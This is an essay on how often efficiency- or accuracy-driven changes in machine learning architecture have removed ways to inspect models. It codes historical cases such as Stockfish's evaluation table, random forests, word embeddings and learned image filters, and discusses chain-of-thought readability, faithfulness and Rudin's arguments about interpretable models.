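# How often efficiency-motivated changes in machine learning architecture have removed a way to inspect models

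## What counts as an interpretability handle, and as losing one

Stockfish, a free chess program, has a command that used to print a table scoring a position under headings any player would recognise, such as mobility, threats and king safety. In 2024, according to the release note for version 16.1, its developers removed the hand-written rules behind that table and left only neural networks to evaluate positions. The command still works, but the sample output in Stockfish's *UCI & Commands* has no line for king safety.

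In machine learning, programs learn from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Engineers have many times replaced one design with another because the new one runs faster, needs less memory or makes fewer mistakes. Sometimes the old design contained something that people had relied on to see what the program was doing. How often the replacement removed it affects what we should expect from the next change of design.

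An interpretability handle, or handle for short, is a specific part or output of a system that people can read, measure or alter to learn why the system behaves as it does. Examples include the king-safety score, a single rule in a decision tree, and the text in which a chatbot works through a sum before answering. Inspectability is how much a person can learn about a system's workings from the available handles with reasonable effort. The definition limits effort because, with unlimited time, somebody could trace every multiplication in any program.

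*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (2026) sets a stricter standard for what it calls the checkpoints inside a model. A person must be able to understand each checkpoint as it stands and to change what the model does next by intervening on it. That standard suits designing new systems, but it would exclude much of what people have used to study existing ones, including measurements that only a specialist can read. The looser definition is therefore better for a history.

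### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a long calculation that uses adjustable numbers called weights. Training corrects the weights a little at a time over many examples, and afterwards they normally stay fixed. The calculation runs in layers, each of which uses its weights to combine a list of numbers into a new list for the next layer. The numbers in these lists are called activations. They change with the input, and they aren't labeled with what they represent.

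Language models take in and produce tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first swaps each token for an embedding, a learned list of numbers that stands for the token and whose single numbers usually have no name. Most large language models are transformers, and a transformer layer has two parts. The attention part lets each position in the text draw on other positions. From the activations at each position it computes three lists of numbers: a query q, a key k and a value v. The weight that position i gives to position j is then

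aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where d is the length of the query and key lists and the sum runs over every position that i can draw on. The weights for one position add up to 1, and the position receives the average of the values v under those weights. Set out as a table, the numbers aᵢⱼ form an attention map, which shows how much each position draws on every other. A large model computes many of these maps, several in every layer.

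The feed-forward part of the layer then works on each position separately. It produces no such table, only more activations.

After its last layer, the model gives a probability for every token it knows. The program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A chain of thought is the text a model writes this way while working on a problem, before its answer. Anyone who knows the language can read it, unlike anything else inside a transformer. Between one written token and the next, a standard transformer can perform only as many steps in a row as its layers allow, so longer reasoning has to pass through the text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) calls the points where this happens "interpretable bottlenecks" and measures the longest run of computation between them, the opaque serial depth. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial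 Depth* (2026) explains that in a standard transformer this depth grows in proportion to the number of layers, if written tokens count as readable and activations as unreadable.

### Following a model, reading its parts, explaining its outputs

People have wanted quite different things from an "interpretable" model, and Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, distinguished several of them. The most demanding is being able to follow the whole model. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person could take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the prediction. Size alone can make this impossible, so a deep enough decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

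Being able to read a model's individual parts is a less demanding standard. Lipton calls a model decomposable when each input, weight and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. For example, a branch in a decision tree might pick out patients with high blood pressure. These explanations can still mislead. In a simple model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age and infancy.

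Other methods leave the model unchanged and explain its outputs afterwards, which Lipton calls post-hoc explanation. The explanation may be a sentence, a picture of the pixels that mattered or a list of similar past cases. It can be useful, and the model keeps its accuracy, but the explanation is not guaranteed to describe the model's actual calculation. Lipton's example is a game-playing system whose strategy a second model puts into words. The developers trained the second model to reproduce explanations that human players had given, so its explanations may sound right whatever the first model is doing.

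Lipton's remaining category, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure, such as whether anyone can prove that training will settle on a single solution. Later papers use the phrase in other senses, so it is best avoided. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by Lipton's kinds of transparency but applies this one to the mathematical path from input to output. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean whether people can use snapshots of a model's intermediate states to reconstruct how it reached its output.

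These distinctions narrow the search to losses of readable parts and of whatever post-hoc methods operate on. There is little simulatability left to lose, because nobody could step through a modern language model from end to end even before the latest changes. A single change can also make a model easier to interpret in one way and harder in another. Lipton observes that simple linear models often need heavily engineered inputs to match a deep network's accuracy, which makes their parts hard to understand, whereas the deep network takes in raw data that a person can at least recognise. Any claim that such a change made models "less interpretable" should therefore specify which handle is meant, much as Lipton asks of all claims about interpretability.

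### Reach, faithfulness and use

It helps to distinguish whether people can access a handle, whether it is faithful, and whether anyone uses it, because an accessible handle can be worthless and people can ignore an excellent one.

Whether a handle is available depends on who wants to use it. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) point out in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most methods for studying a model's internals need direct access to its weights and activations, which outsiders do not have for the proprietary models that cause the most concern. A company that keeps its weights private denies outsiders these handles without changing the model's design. That is a real loss, but efficiency did not cause it, so it should be treated separately from a change of architecture.

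Faithfulness is the degree to which what a handle shows matches what caused the system's behaviour. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. The paper describes a hypothetical system that explains a model's answer by highlighting random content words in the text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would do better with this system than without it because the highlighted punctuation reveals the errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

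So user performance cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion of its quality cannot either. Researchers have to test the explanation against the model. In an erasure test, for instance, they delete the words that the explanation ranks highest and check whether the model's decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail such tests in some cases, because explanations leave things out to simplify. They want researchers to grade faithfulness by degree, perhaps separately for each task or kind of input.

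Researchers disagree about whether models called inherently interpretable need to be tested for faithfulness. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability research, treats faithfulness as given by construction in such models. Jacovi and Goldberg regard "inherently interpretable" as a claim that somebody still has to verify. The first view seems right for a short decision tree, because a person who reads the tree is reading the calculation itself. But researchers had also called attention maps inherently interpretable, and later work cast doubt on that. An attention map gives the weights on other positions but leaves out the values those positions supplied and everything the feed-forward part did next. This history includes handles of both kinds, so Jacovi and Goldberg's more cautious view suits it better.

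Losing an unfaithful handle does little harm. Saliency maps, for example, are pictures that mark the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's output. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested them by replacing the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output end, and redrawing the maps at each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that depends on the learning should change. Maps based on the plain gradient (how much the output shifts when a pixel changes slightly) did change. Maps from a method called Guided Backpropagation stayed the same however many layers were randomized. They also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a filter that picks out outlines without a trained model or training data. If a new architecture had made Guided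 Backpropagation impossible to run, engineers debugging a classifier would have lost a picture that looks the same for a trained model and a randomized one, and they might have been better off without it.

The chess table was an imperfect guide even before it disappeared. In a sample printout that Sobczyk (2021) attached to a change in the program (*Dev Builds » 20210619-0957*), the score from the named terms was −1.00, with White behind, while the neural network's score was +1.54, with White ahead.

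Use is harder to establish. Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the decisions people make that they would not have made without it, and they think the field has so far done poorly by that standard. At a 2025 workshop on the subject, 21.8% of the submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough. But *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies of industry, finds that since 2023 practitioners have been adopting interpretability toolkits and adapting the explanations to the people who need them.

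The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. The review describes practitioners customising SHAP and LIME, which are model-agnostic. They estimate which inputs mattered from how outputs change when the inputs are varied, so they don't need any particular component inside the model. Much of the research that Orgad and colleagues criticise concerns internals. If this split is typical, a change of architecture can remove an internal handle without affecting the tools in everyday use, and few people will have reason to complain.

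### The case record

Each case record lists five facts about a past change: the motive for it, the handle people had before, the effect on that handle, when anyone noticed the effect, and whether anyone later recovered the handle. The record gives the effect one of five codes.

| Code | What happened to the handle |
|---|---|
| Lost | The new design lacks it, and nothing else in the design does the same job at reasonable cost |
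| Weakened | People can still reach it, but it shows less, costs more or is less faithful |
| Moved elsewhere | The same information is available from another part of the system or through an extra step |
| Unchanged | It works as it did before |
| Gained | The new design offers a handle that the old one lacked |

The codes record what happened to a handle, not how much the change matters. Guided Backpropagation would count as lost if a new design ruled it out, however useful it was, so a count of losses alone will tend to overstate the damage.

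The hardest coding decision is between "lost" and "moved elsewhere", because it can depend on whether anyone has looked. DiffusionGemma, the model that Engels and colleagues examined at Google DeepMind, writes by revising a whole block of tokens over many passes, and each pass sends both tokens and lists of numbers to the next. The upper bound on its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the ordinary Gemma model from which Google adapted it if those lists count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable. The researchers found that they could reduce the lists to a few likely tokens at each position without hurting benchmark scores, and that most of the likelier tokens were recognisable guesses at the words to come. Without that experiment, "lost" would have looked like the obvious code, and some handles in the historical record may be coded "lost" only because nobody ran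 an equivalent experiment.

An effect counts as noticed at the time if anyone, including the people who made the change, stated it in print within two years of the change's introduction. General complaints about black boxes do not count, since they would apply equally to the earlier design. This test misses effects that people discussed but never published, so it probably undercounts how many were noticed.

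The strict class contains changes made mainly to save computation, memory or time. The broad class adds changes made for accuracy or to save human labour. Papers often advertise speed and accuracy together, so identifying the main motive takes some judgement. Stockfish's switch to a neural network falls only in the broad class, because Stockfish's *introducing nnue evaluation* justified the network on the grounds that it played better chess.

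Finally, the record includes only widely adopted changes, of which there are thirteen. Most proposed architectures never replace anything, so they remove no handles. The record would miss any efficient design that engineers turned down because they could not see inside it. The resulting share therefore describes adopted changes rather than the risk attached to a new proposal, and it also depends on the choice of reference class.

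## Theory: why efficiency might work against inspection, and why it might not

A short argument suggests that the case records should be full of losses. It has three premises.

1. Handles are often intermediate results, and it costs something to compute them, store them or keep them in terms that people understand.
2. Developers choose designs for low cost and high accuracy, and over time this removes any part that does not pay for itself.
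3. Developers rarely count ease of inspection among the things they are choosing for.

If these premises are all true, ways to inspect models will tend to disappear as designs improve, even though nobody wants to remove them. Each premise is partly right, but the exceptions are large enough to make the conclusion uncertain.

### How a handle disappears

The mildest loss occurs when a program stops storing numbers that it could still compute. Suppose one position in a text draws on three others, whose values are 4, 10 and 8, and the exponentials in the attention formula come to 1, 2 and 1. The textbook method divides each exponential by their sum, stores the weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, and takes the weighted average, which is 8. A more efficient program keeps two running totals, one of the exponentials (1, then 3, then 4) and one of the exponentials multiplied by the values (4, then 24, then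 32). It then divides 32 by 4 and also gets 8, without ever storing the three weights. This saves considerable memory, because the attention map, the full table of weights, can have 100 million entries for a text of 10,000 tokens. Anyone who wants the map can still compute it from the queries and keys, but storing it takes as much memory as before.

Merging two separately built stages usually does more damage. The first stage of a braking system might measure the width of the car ahead in a camera image, w pixels, and convert it to a distance of 1,000/w metres. The second stage brakes if the distance is under 20 metres. The rule "brake if w is over 50" makes the same decisions without the division, but it no longer produces a distance that an engineer could check with a tape measure. If a new lens doubles every width, both systems will brake too early, but only the two-stage system will also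 show 10 metres where the tape shows 20. The engineer can still work out the distance when the rule is this simple, but a network that learns to brake directly from pixels may not compute a distance at all.

A named quantity can also become part of an unnamed mixture. Suppose a lender scores applicants as 3x − 2y, where x is income and y is debt, and then replaces these inputs with u = x + y and v = x − y. The score 0.5u + 2.5v is the same for every applicant, but neither 0.5 nor 2.5 is the weight on debt. Anyone who knows how u and v were defined can easily recover that weight, but a trained network doesn't come with such definitions. Mixtures improve efficiency when there are fewer of them than the named quantities they replace. A vocabulary of 50,000 words needs 50,000 columns if each word has its own, but perhaps only 300 if each word is represented by an embedding.

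### What developers select for

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the best-known account of what wins in AI research, argues that general methods which exploit ever cheaper computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human knowledge. In a 1970s speech recognition contest sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, statistical models beat systems that drew on knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract but did far less computation. In computer vision, researchers replaced hand-designed searches for edges and cylinders with networks that learn their own features. Sutton thinks that building in human knowledge always helps at first but later holds progress back, and he advises researchers to stop looking for "simple ways to think about the contents of minds".

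This supports the second premise only in part. The winning methods in Sutton's essay used more computation than the losing ones, so the essay is relevant to changes made for accuracy or to save human labour, and much less to the strict class. Being readable is also different from being built on human knowledge. The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which works through explicit sequences of moves that a player can follow. Stockfish also searches, and it kept its hand-written king-safety term until 2024.

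*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) addresses selection for efficiency more directly, arguing that research ideas often succeed because they suit the available machines and software. Ordinary processors have to pass data through a narrow channel to memory, which made them bad at the matrix multiplications that neural networks need. Graphics chips, built for video games, do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats, and a year later another group solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. A design that departs from plain matrix multiplication runs less efficiently on graphics chips. Hooker's example is capsule networks, image classifiers meant to capture how the parts of an object fit together, which run reasonably well on ordinary processors and very badly on graphics chips.

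By the same reasoning, a readable component can slow a model down even when it needs little arithmetic, because it interrupts the operations that the chip does fast. But hardware and software do not always put readable systems at a disadvantage. From the 1960s to the mid-1980s the favoured programming languages, LISP and Prolog, suited systems of logical rules, and Hooker thinks this helps to explain why rule-based AI stayed popular for so long and neural networks caught on only later.

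Specialised hardware can also slow the removal of ways to inspect models. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers may lock the field into that architecture and hold back alternatives such as text diffusion, the method behind DiffusionGemma. But this would also keep attention in use for longer, so people could continue to learn whatever they can from it.

### Whether readable models have to be less accurate

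All this assumes that readable models perform worse, which people have disputed for a quarter of a century. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman wrote that accurate predictors generally have to be complex, and called the conflict the Occam dilemma. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) recounts that he graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction. Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at the company Fair, Isaac, objected at the time that an interpretable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 weights on his data. Breiman replied that this was an exception.

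Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. DARPA had published a chart of the supposed trade-off with no data behind it and no units on its axes. Rudin's main counterexample concerns COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County in Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences had similar error rates. An algorithm called CORELS found the rules by minimising

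(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

so that with λ = 0.01 a further rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Matching COMPAS, however, does not show that three rules can match the best learned model, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Credit data provide a fairer test. In a 2018 contest, entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it, and an interpretable model won one of the prizes with no loss of accuracy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) later reported a single decision tree that matched the black boxes on the same data, with 72.3% accuracy.

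Why should this happen? Rudin's answer uses another of Breiman's ideas, the Rashomon effect, which takes its name from a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes. Many different models can describe the same data about equally well. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set for a class of models F as

R(F, θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

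where L is the average error on the training data, f* is the model with the lowest error and θ is the tolerance. If the best model gets 10% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, every model with an error of 11% or less belongs to the set. Now suppose that the set is large, and that simple functions can closely approximate complicated ones. Then somewhere near one of the good complicated models there is probably a simple model that is nearly as good. Computing the size of the set can be hard, but Semenova and colleagues suggest a cheap clue: if very different algorithms score about the same on a data set, its Rashomon set may well be large.

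Noise makes large sets of about equally good models more likely. When outcomes are partly random, as loan defaults are, complicated models fit the noise and do worse on new cases. People then switch to simpler classes of model, where about equally good models make up a larger share of the candidates.

The argument is persuasive for the problems it covers, but it doesn't cover most of the AI that now worries people. Rudin says the Rashomon effect may be weaker on problems without noise, such as recognizing a chair in a picture, where the right answer doesn't vary. Rudin puts vision and language in this category, and complex neural networks dominate both. There are partial exceptions. For example, Rudin's colleagues added a layer to image classifiers to compare parts of a picture with parts of training examples, such as the head of a particular kind of sparrow. The resulting classifiers were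 about as accurate as the original networks. Nobody has shown that a language model has an equally accurate interpretable counterpart. Most of the evidence for the Rashomon argument also comes from Rudin and collaborators, who build interpretable models and presumably try harder than most people to make them work.

Even where a simple model exists, finding it can be computationally hard in the worst case, and Rudin concedes that it takes expertise to define what "interpretable" means in each field. Once found, a list of three rules takes almost no compute to run. A readable model can therefore be easy to run but hard to develop, and its developers are the ones who choose which kind of model to build.

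### What happens to a property that nobody asks for

If several models are equally accurate, something other than accuracy determines which one people get. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues repeatedly trained models for vision, medical imaging, language and health records, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes a network's starting weights. The versions scored alike on ordinary test data but differed on stress tests, which measured, for example, performance on altered inputs or for separate groups of people. The researchers conclude that a training procedure that responds only to accuracy returns an arbitrary one of the accurate models. They also found signs that developers could require better behaviour without giving up accuracy.

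None of these tests measured how easy the models were to inspect, so applying the result to handles is an inference. An arbitrary choice is also different from a choice against readability, but it may be enough to lose a handle when readable versions are rare. The lender's score can use infinitely many pairs of mixtures, and hardly any of them have income in one slot and debt in the other. A pair chosen at random would almost never be that one, even if keeping income and debt separate had no disadvantage.

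Steady pressure to save memory and time adds to this bad luck. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a mathematical model in which an AI system pursues an objective that omits some of what its user wants, in a world of limited resources. The paper gives conditions under which pursuing that objective indefinitely makes the user's overall outcome arbitrarily bad. Inspection could be one of the things omitted, if it competes with speed for memory or time. The analogy is limited because a single architecture change is not indefinite optimisation. The paper's remedies include letting the objective refer to everything the user cares about and letting the user revise it over time. Engineers can do both if they notice what they have lost.

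Sometimes being able to inspect a model also helps improve its performance. Rudin worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, including manhole fires, from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Readable models let the team find and correct mistakes in the data, which improved the predictions by much more than the choice of algorithm did. Developers who need to debug a system therefore benefit from keeping some ways to inspect it. They have an even stronger reason to keep a chain of thought as long as the model needs the text to reach its answer, because removing it would make the model worse.

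### Savings that add structure

Some efficiency changes give people more to inspect, or at least less to examine at once. If an artificial neuron has 1,000 incoming weights and pruning sets 990 of them to zero, only ten connections are left to trace. A mixture-of-experts layer is made of many sub-networks, called experts, and saves computation by having a router activate only a few of them for each token. The router's choices are a record that an ordinary layer does not produce. The remaining connections or the chosen experts may still mean nothing to a person. Rudin notes that sparsity among pixels does not make an image classifier easier to understand.

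A smaller model is not always more efficient to run, either. Hooker reported in 2020 that removing individual weights compressed networks very well but did not suit most chips then in use, although the first hardware designed for sparsity had reached the market. Training a network to be sparse from the start can take more compute than it saves. Where it does, people concerned only with efficiency would not choose it, even though it is the change that most helps inspection.

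Earlier systems may also have been harder to inspect than they seem. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, considers a diagram in which the season affects both rain and the use of a sprinkler, and either can wet the pavement. The post argues that the diagram seems transparent because of its labels. The mathematics doesn't use the words "rain" and "sprinkler", and if someone replaced them with random strings, a reader would have to work out what each node stood for, just as with a neuron. Commenters answered that five unlabelled quantities are far easier to work out than 5,000, and that people can fix the meaning of a part in advance and build the rest around it. The commenters are right about small systems that people specify by hand. The distance in the braking example is more than a label,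 since someone with a tape measure can prove it wrong. The post's argument is stronger for a model with billions of learned parts, because nobody will have labelled them.

Large learned matrices are in some ways easier to inspect than the designs that might replace them. Researchers with access can read any number, change it and rerun the calculation. A chip that stored its weights as physical quantities might make it laborious to read even one, and a network whose units fired at irregular times, as brain cells do, would be harder to follow than one that computes layer by layer. A change can therefore look worse when compared with the previous design than when compared with other designs that could have done the same job.

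### Predictions the record could contradict

If saving resources works against inspection, lost or weakened handles should outnumber new ones, especially in the strict class. A record with as many gains as losses would refute that. The type of saving should also matter. When a program merely stops storing a result, people should be able to recompute it, but quantities that disappeared into merged stages or unnamed mixtures should mostly stay lost. If merged stages proved easy to recover, that would suggest that learned systems keep more of the old intermediate results than the argument assumes.

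The premise that developers ignore inspection can also be tested. If it is true, the people who introduced these changes should seldom have mentioned the effect on inspection, and hardly anyone should have accepted a slower program to keep a way to inspect the model. If the Rashomon argument is right, readable models should be able to return on noisy tabular data without a loss of accuracy. If people abandoned them there anyway, the need for accuracy cannot be the reason. Rudin would blame researchers' training in deep learning, toolkits that offer little support for interpretable methods, and reviewers who reject papers without a gain in performance.

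## Papers as evidence: from readable features to learned ones

In five of the thirteen changes, researchers replaced something people had written or could read with something a program learned from data. Most wanted better accuracy or less manual work, and some of the new designs needed more computation than the old ones. These cases are therefore better evidence about the broad class than about the strict one.

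### From one decision tree to a forest

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that a reader can follow from the top to a prediction. In the late 1970s Leo Breiman built one to study delays in Colorado's criminal courts and presented it to the state's judges. One of the questions was whether a case was in District N, where cases took longer. In *Statistical Modeling*, Breiman (2001) recalls overhearing one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

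A random forest replaces the single tree with, say, 50 or 100. Each tree is trained on a random resample of the data and can use only a few randomly chosen variables at each question. The forest's prediction is the majority vote of its trees. This cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% in a letter-recognition test and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer data, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes data. Growing 100 trees takes more computation than growing one, so the motive was accuracy.

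Breiman gave random forests an A+ for prediction, but wrote that "on interpretability, they rate an F" because he thought it a Herculean task to work out how the votes of 100 trees produced a majority. His biostatistician friends told him that doctors could interpret logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. He expected doctors to prefer it to a more accurate black box.

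Breiman replied that "the goal is not interpretability, but accurate information", and offered a way to get such information from a forest. The program shuffles one variable's values among cases that a tree did not train on, and measures how much the errors increase. Breiman tried this on records of 155 hepatitis patients with 19 variables, and the readable model, logistic regression, gave a worse account of the disease than the forest did. The forest got 12.3% of cases wrong and the regression 17.4%. Variables 7 and 11 appeared most important from the regression's weights, but a regression on those two alone had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that everybody survives. Variables 12 and 17 appeared most important from shuffling, and a forest using either of them alone had an error rate of 14.3%.

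Shuffling shows which variables matter overall, but not why the forest predicted that a particular patient would die. A path through a single tree does show this. Two statisticians also objected in comments printed with the paper. D. R. Cox argued that predictions about changed conditions become more and more tentative without some understanding of the underlying process. Brad Efron asked in what sense variables 12 and 17 were "important", and wrote that "the whole point of science is to open up black boxes".

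Single trees were unstable. When Breiman removed a random 2–3% of the training data, he could get a quite different tree with almost the same error rate. A tree always shows how it makes its own predictions, but if the court records had been slightly different, the judges might have seen a tree that never mentioned District N.

| Case record | Single trees to random forests |
|---|---|
| Motive | Accuracy (broad class) |
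| Handle before | The path of questions behind each prediction |
| Effect | Lost |
| Noticed at the time | Yes, by Breiman himself in 2001 |
| Recovered | Partly, by measuring the importance of variables |

### From named features to embeddings

Programs that analysed sentences used to depend on features that researchers had designed. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (Collobert, Weston and colleagues, 2011) describes how this worked for finding who did what to whom in a sentence. A parser first divided the sentence into phrases. The program then recorded facts about each phrase, such as its type, its main word and whether it came before or after the verb, and a statistical model learned a weight for each fact.

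One sentence in the paper is "The luxury auto maker last year sold 1,214 cars in the U.S." The table below shows some of its named features next to the first few values of an embedding for each phrase's main word. The embedding values are made up, but real ones are no easier to read.

| Phrase | Named features, relative to "sold" | Embedding of the main word |
|---|---|---|
| The luxury auto maker | noun phrase, before the verb, main word "maker" | 0.12, −0.40, 0.07, … |
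| last year | noun phrase, before the verb, main word "year" | −0.31, 0.05, 0.22, … |
| 1,214 cars | noun phrase, after the verb, main word "cars" | 0.18, −0.36, −0.11, … |
| in the U.S. | prepositional phrase, after the verb, main word "in" | 0.02, 0.27, −0.09, … |

A program might mistake "last year" for the seller, because it is also a noun phrase before the verb. An engineer looking at the named features could see the problem and add a feature that marks expressions of time. Researchers extended systems like this, and one group added 12 new types of feature. With embeddings, the engineer can see that "maker" and "year" have different numbers, but not which of those numbers, if any, relate to time.

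The old systems were still far from transparent. A model with a weight for every pairing of 10,000 main words with the task's 186 labels needs 1.86 million weights for that feature alone. The features could also be wrong, since they came from the output of other programs. The most accurate system used six parses of each sentence.

Collobert and colleagues replaced most of these features with embeddings and a neural network. Their main aim was to avoid designing features for every task, which they acknowledge meant "disregarding a lot of prior knowledge". They also expected critics to ask why the field should forget its expertise in feature design, but that objection is not about losing the ability to inspect the result.

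The new program took 51 seconds to label a test set that took the best older system 6,253 seconds. It was slightly less accurate on this task, scoring 75.49 out of 100 against 77.92, but it narrowly beat the older systems on simpler tasks. It kept a few named features, such as capital letters and a list of known names.

Two years later, the method now known as word2vec made embeddings cheap. Its paper, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, advertises efficiency in the title, but the comparison is with earlier neural networks. It measures cost by how many parameters the program has to access for each training example:

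earlier network: N·D + N·D·H + H·log₂V

word2vec: N·D + D·log₂V

Here N is the number of surrounding words, D the length of an embedding, H the size of the network's hidden layer and V the size of the vocabulary. If N is 10, D is 100, H is 500 and V is a million, the earlier network needs about 511,000 parameters and word2vec about 3,000. The saving comes from removing the hidden layer. This change did not remove any readable features, because the dimensions of the earlier network's embeddings had no names either.

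Efficiency did help the replacement spread. Mikolov and colleagues could train embeddings on 1.6 billion words in less than a day. In Nautilus' *Last Words* (2017), a reprint of a 2015 article, the computational linguist Christopher Manning wrote that language processing had so far gained more from word vectors than from deep networks themselves. The change therefore belongs in the broad class, but it could reasonably be placed in the strict one, so any strict count should be done both with and without it.

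Embeddings also gave people something new to examine, because some relationships between words are readable in the vectors even when the individual numbers are not. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". On a test of almost 20,000 such analogies, one version of word2vec correctly answered 55% of the questions about meaning and 59% of those about grammar.

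### Can people read the dimensions of an embedding?

Researchers soon tried to make the individual numbers readable too. Murphy, Talukdar and Mitchell (2012), in *Learning Effective and Interpretable Semantic Models using Non-Negative Sparse Embedding*, started with embeddings made by singular value decomposition, a standard way to compress a large table of word counts. These embeddings captured similarity well, with "mango" and "plum" among the nearest words to "pear". But the dimension on which "pear" had its largest weight also had high values for "action", "records" and "government".

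They measured the problem with a test called word intrusion. The experimenter takes the five words with the highest values on one dimension, adds a sixth that scores low on it, and asks people to find the intruder. In "bathroom, closet, attic, balcony, quickly, toilet", the intruder is obviously "quickly". If the dimension means nothing to people, they can only guess, and will be right about one time in six.

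Murphy and colleagues' remedy was to make the embeddings sparse, so that each word uses only a few dimensions. For each word, their method looks for a new embedding a that minimises

‖x − aD‖² + λ‖a‖₁, with no number in a below zero

where x is the word's original vector and D is a learned dictionary of patterns. The first term penalises losing information from the original, and the second penalises the total size of the numbers in a, which pushes most of them to zero. With 300 dimensions, people found the intruder 92.33% of the time, compared with 46.33% for the compressed embeddings. The sparse embeddings needed about 1,000 dimensions to do their best work, whereas 200 to 300 were enough for the compressed ones, but each word used only about 51 of the 1,000.

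In *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* (2015), Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues applied a similar method to existing embeddings, including word2vec's, which they called "dense and uninterpretable". Their test had five words, so guessing would succeed 20% of the time. Accuracy on this test rose from 57% to 71%, and the more readable embeddings also did better on language tasks, by 4.2 points on average.

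*SPINE* (Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network to make sparse embeddings. One of the main word2vec dimensions for "internet" had "gases" and "methane" among its top words, while one of *SPINE*'s had "browser", "app" and "downloads". But making the dimensions more coherent lost more of the original information and made the embeddings do worse on other tasks, so *SPINE* limited how much information could be lost.

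*Word Equations* (2020) used a differently constructed test and measured 77% accuracy for Faruqui and colleagues' embeddings. It also found that people did better on its own embeddings when they saw a label for the dimension. *From communities to interpretable network and word embedding* (2024) still calls word intrusion the de facto test, and reports that SPINE and a newer method perform about equally well on it.

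Today's large language models still use dense embeddings, so developers have mostly not restored this way to inspect models, though researchers have shown how. The test also shows only that people find a dimension coherent, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility. It doesn't show that a model with this embedding uses the "fruit" dimension as information about fruit.

Whether anyone noticed the loss in time depends on the starting date. Murphy and colleagues published 21 months after Collobert and colleagues and a month before word2vec. Faruqui and colleagues, who tested word2vec itself, published 29 months after it. The Murphy paper is enough to count the loss as noticed in time, because the problem it describes is common to dense embeddings.

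| Case record | Named text features to embeddings |
|---|---|
| Motive | Saving labour, then computation (broad class, arguably strict) |
| Handle before | Features with names, which engineers could check and add to |
| Effect | Lost, with a gain in readable relationships between words |
| Noticed at the time | Yes, by others in 2012 |
| Recovered | Partly in research, rarely in use |

### From image descriptors to learned filters

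Hand-crafted features dominated computer vision until 2012, according to Gundersen's *A History of Large Language Models*. A common method, called bag of features, found distinctive points in a picture and described the patch around each with a fixed formula, for example by measuring the edges in each direction. It then sorted the patches into types, counted how many there were of each, and passed the counts to a classifier.

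An engineer knew exactly what the formula measured. If the system confused a zebra with a striped shirt, the engineer could work out that it counted stripes without recording how they were arranged, and add information about position. Later stages were harder to read. A program usually created the types by grouping similar patches, so a type had no name and might not match anything a person would pick out.

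AlexNet, a convolutional neural network, learned its own features instead. It slides small learned filters across the image, and each layer combines the results of the one before. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, AlexNet's five best guesses missed the correct label for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The motive for learning features was accuracy, and AlexNet needed graphics chips to train on so many images.

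People started trying to see what the filters had learned almost at once. In 2013 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a method that runs the network's operations roughly in reverse to show which pattern of pixels activated a given unit. Units in early layers responded to edges and colours, and some in later layers responded to objects such as dogs' faces. As with Rudin's manhole data, looking inside the system also helped to improve it. The pictures revealed faults in AlexNet's first layers, and correcting them made the network more accurate.

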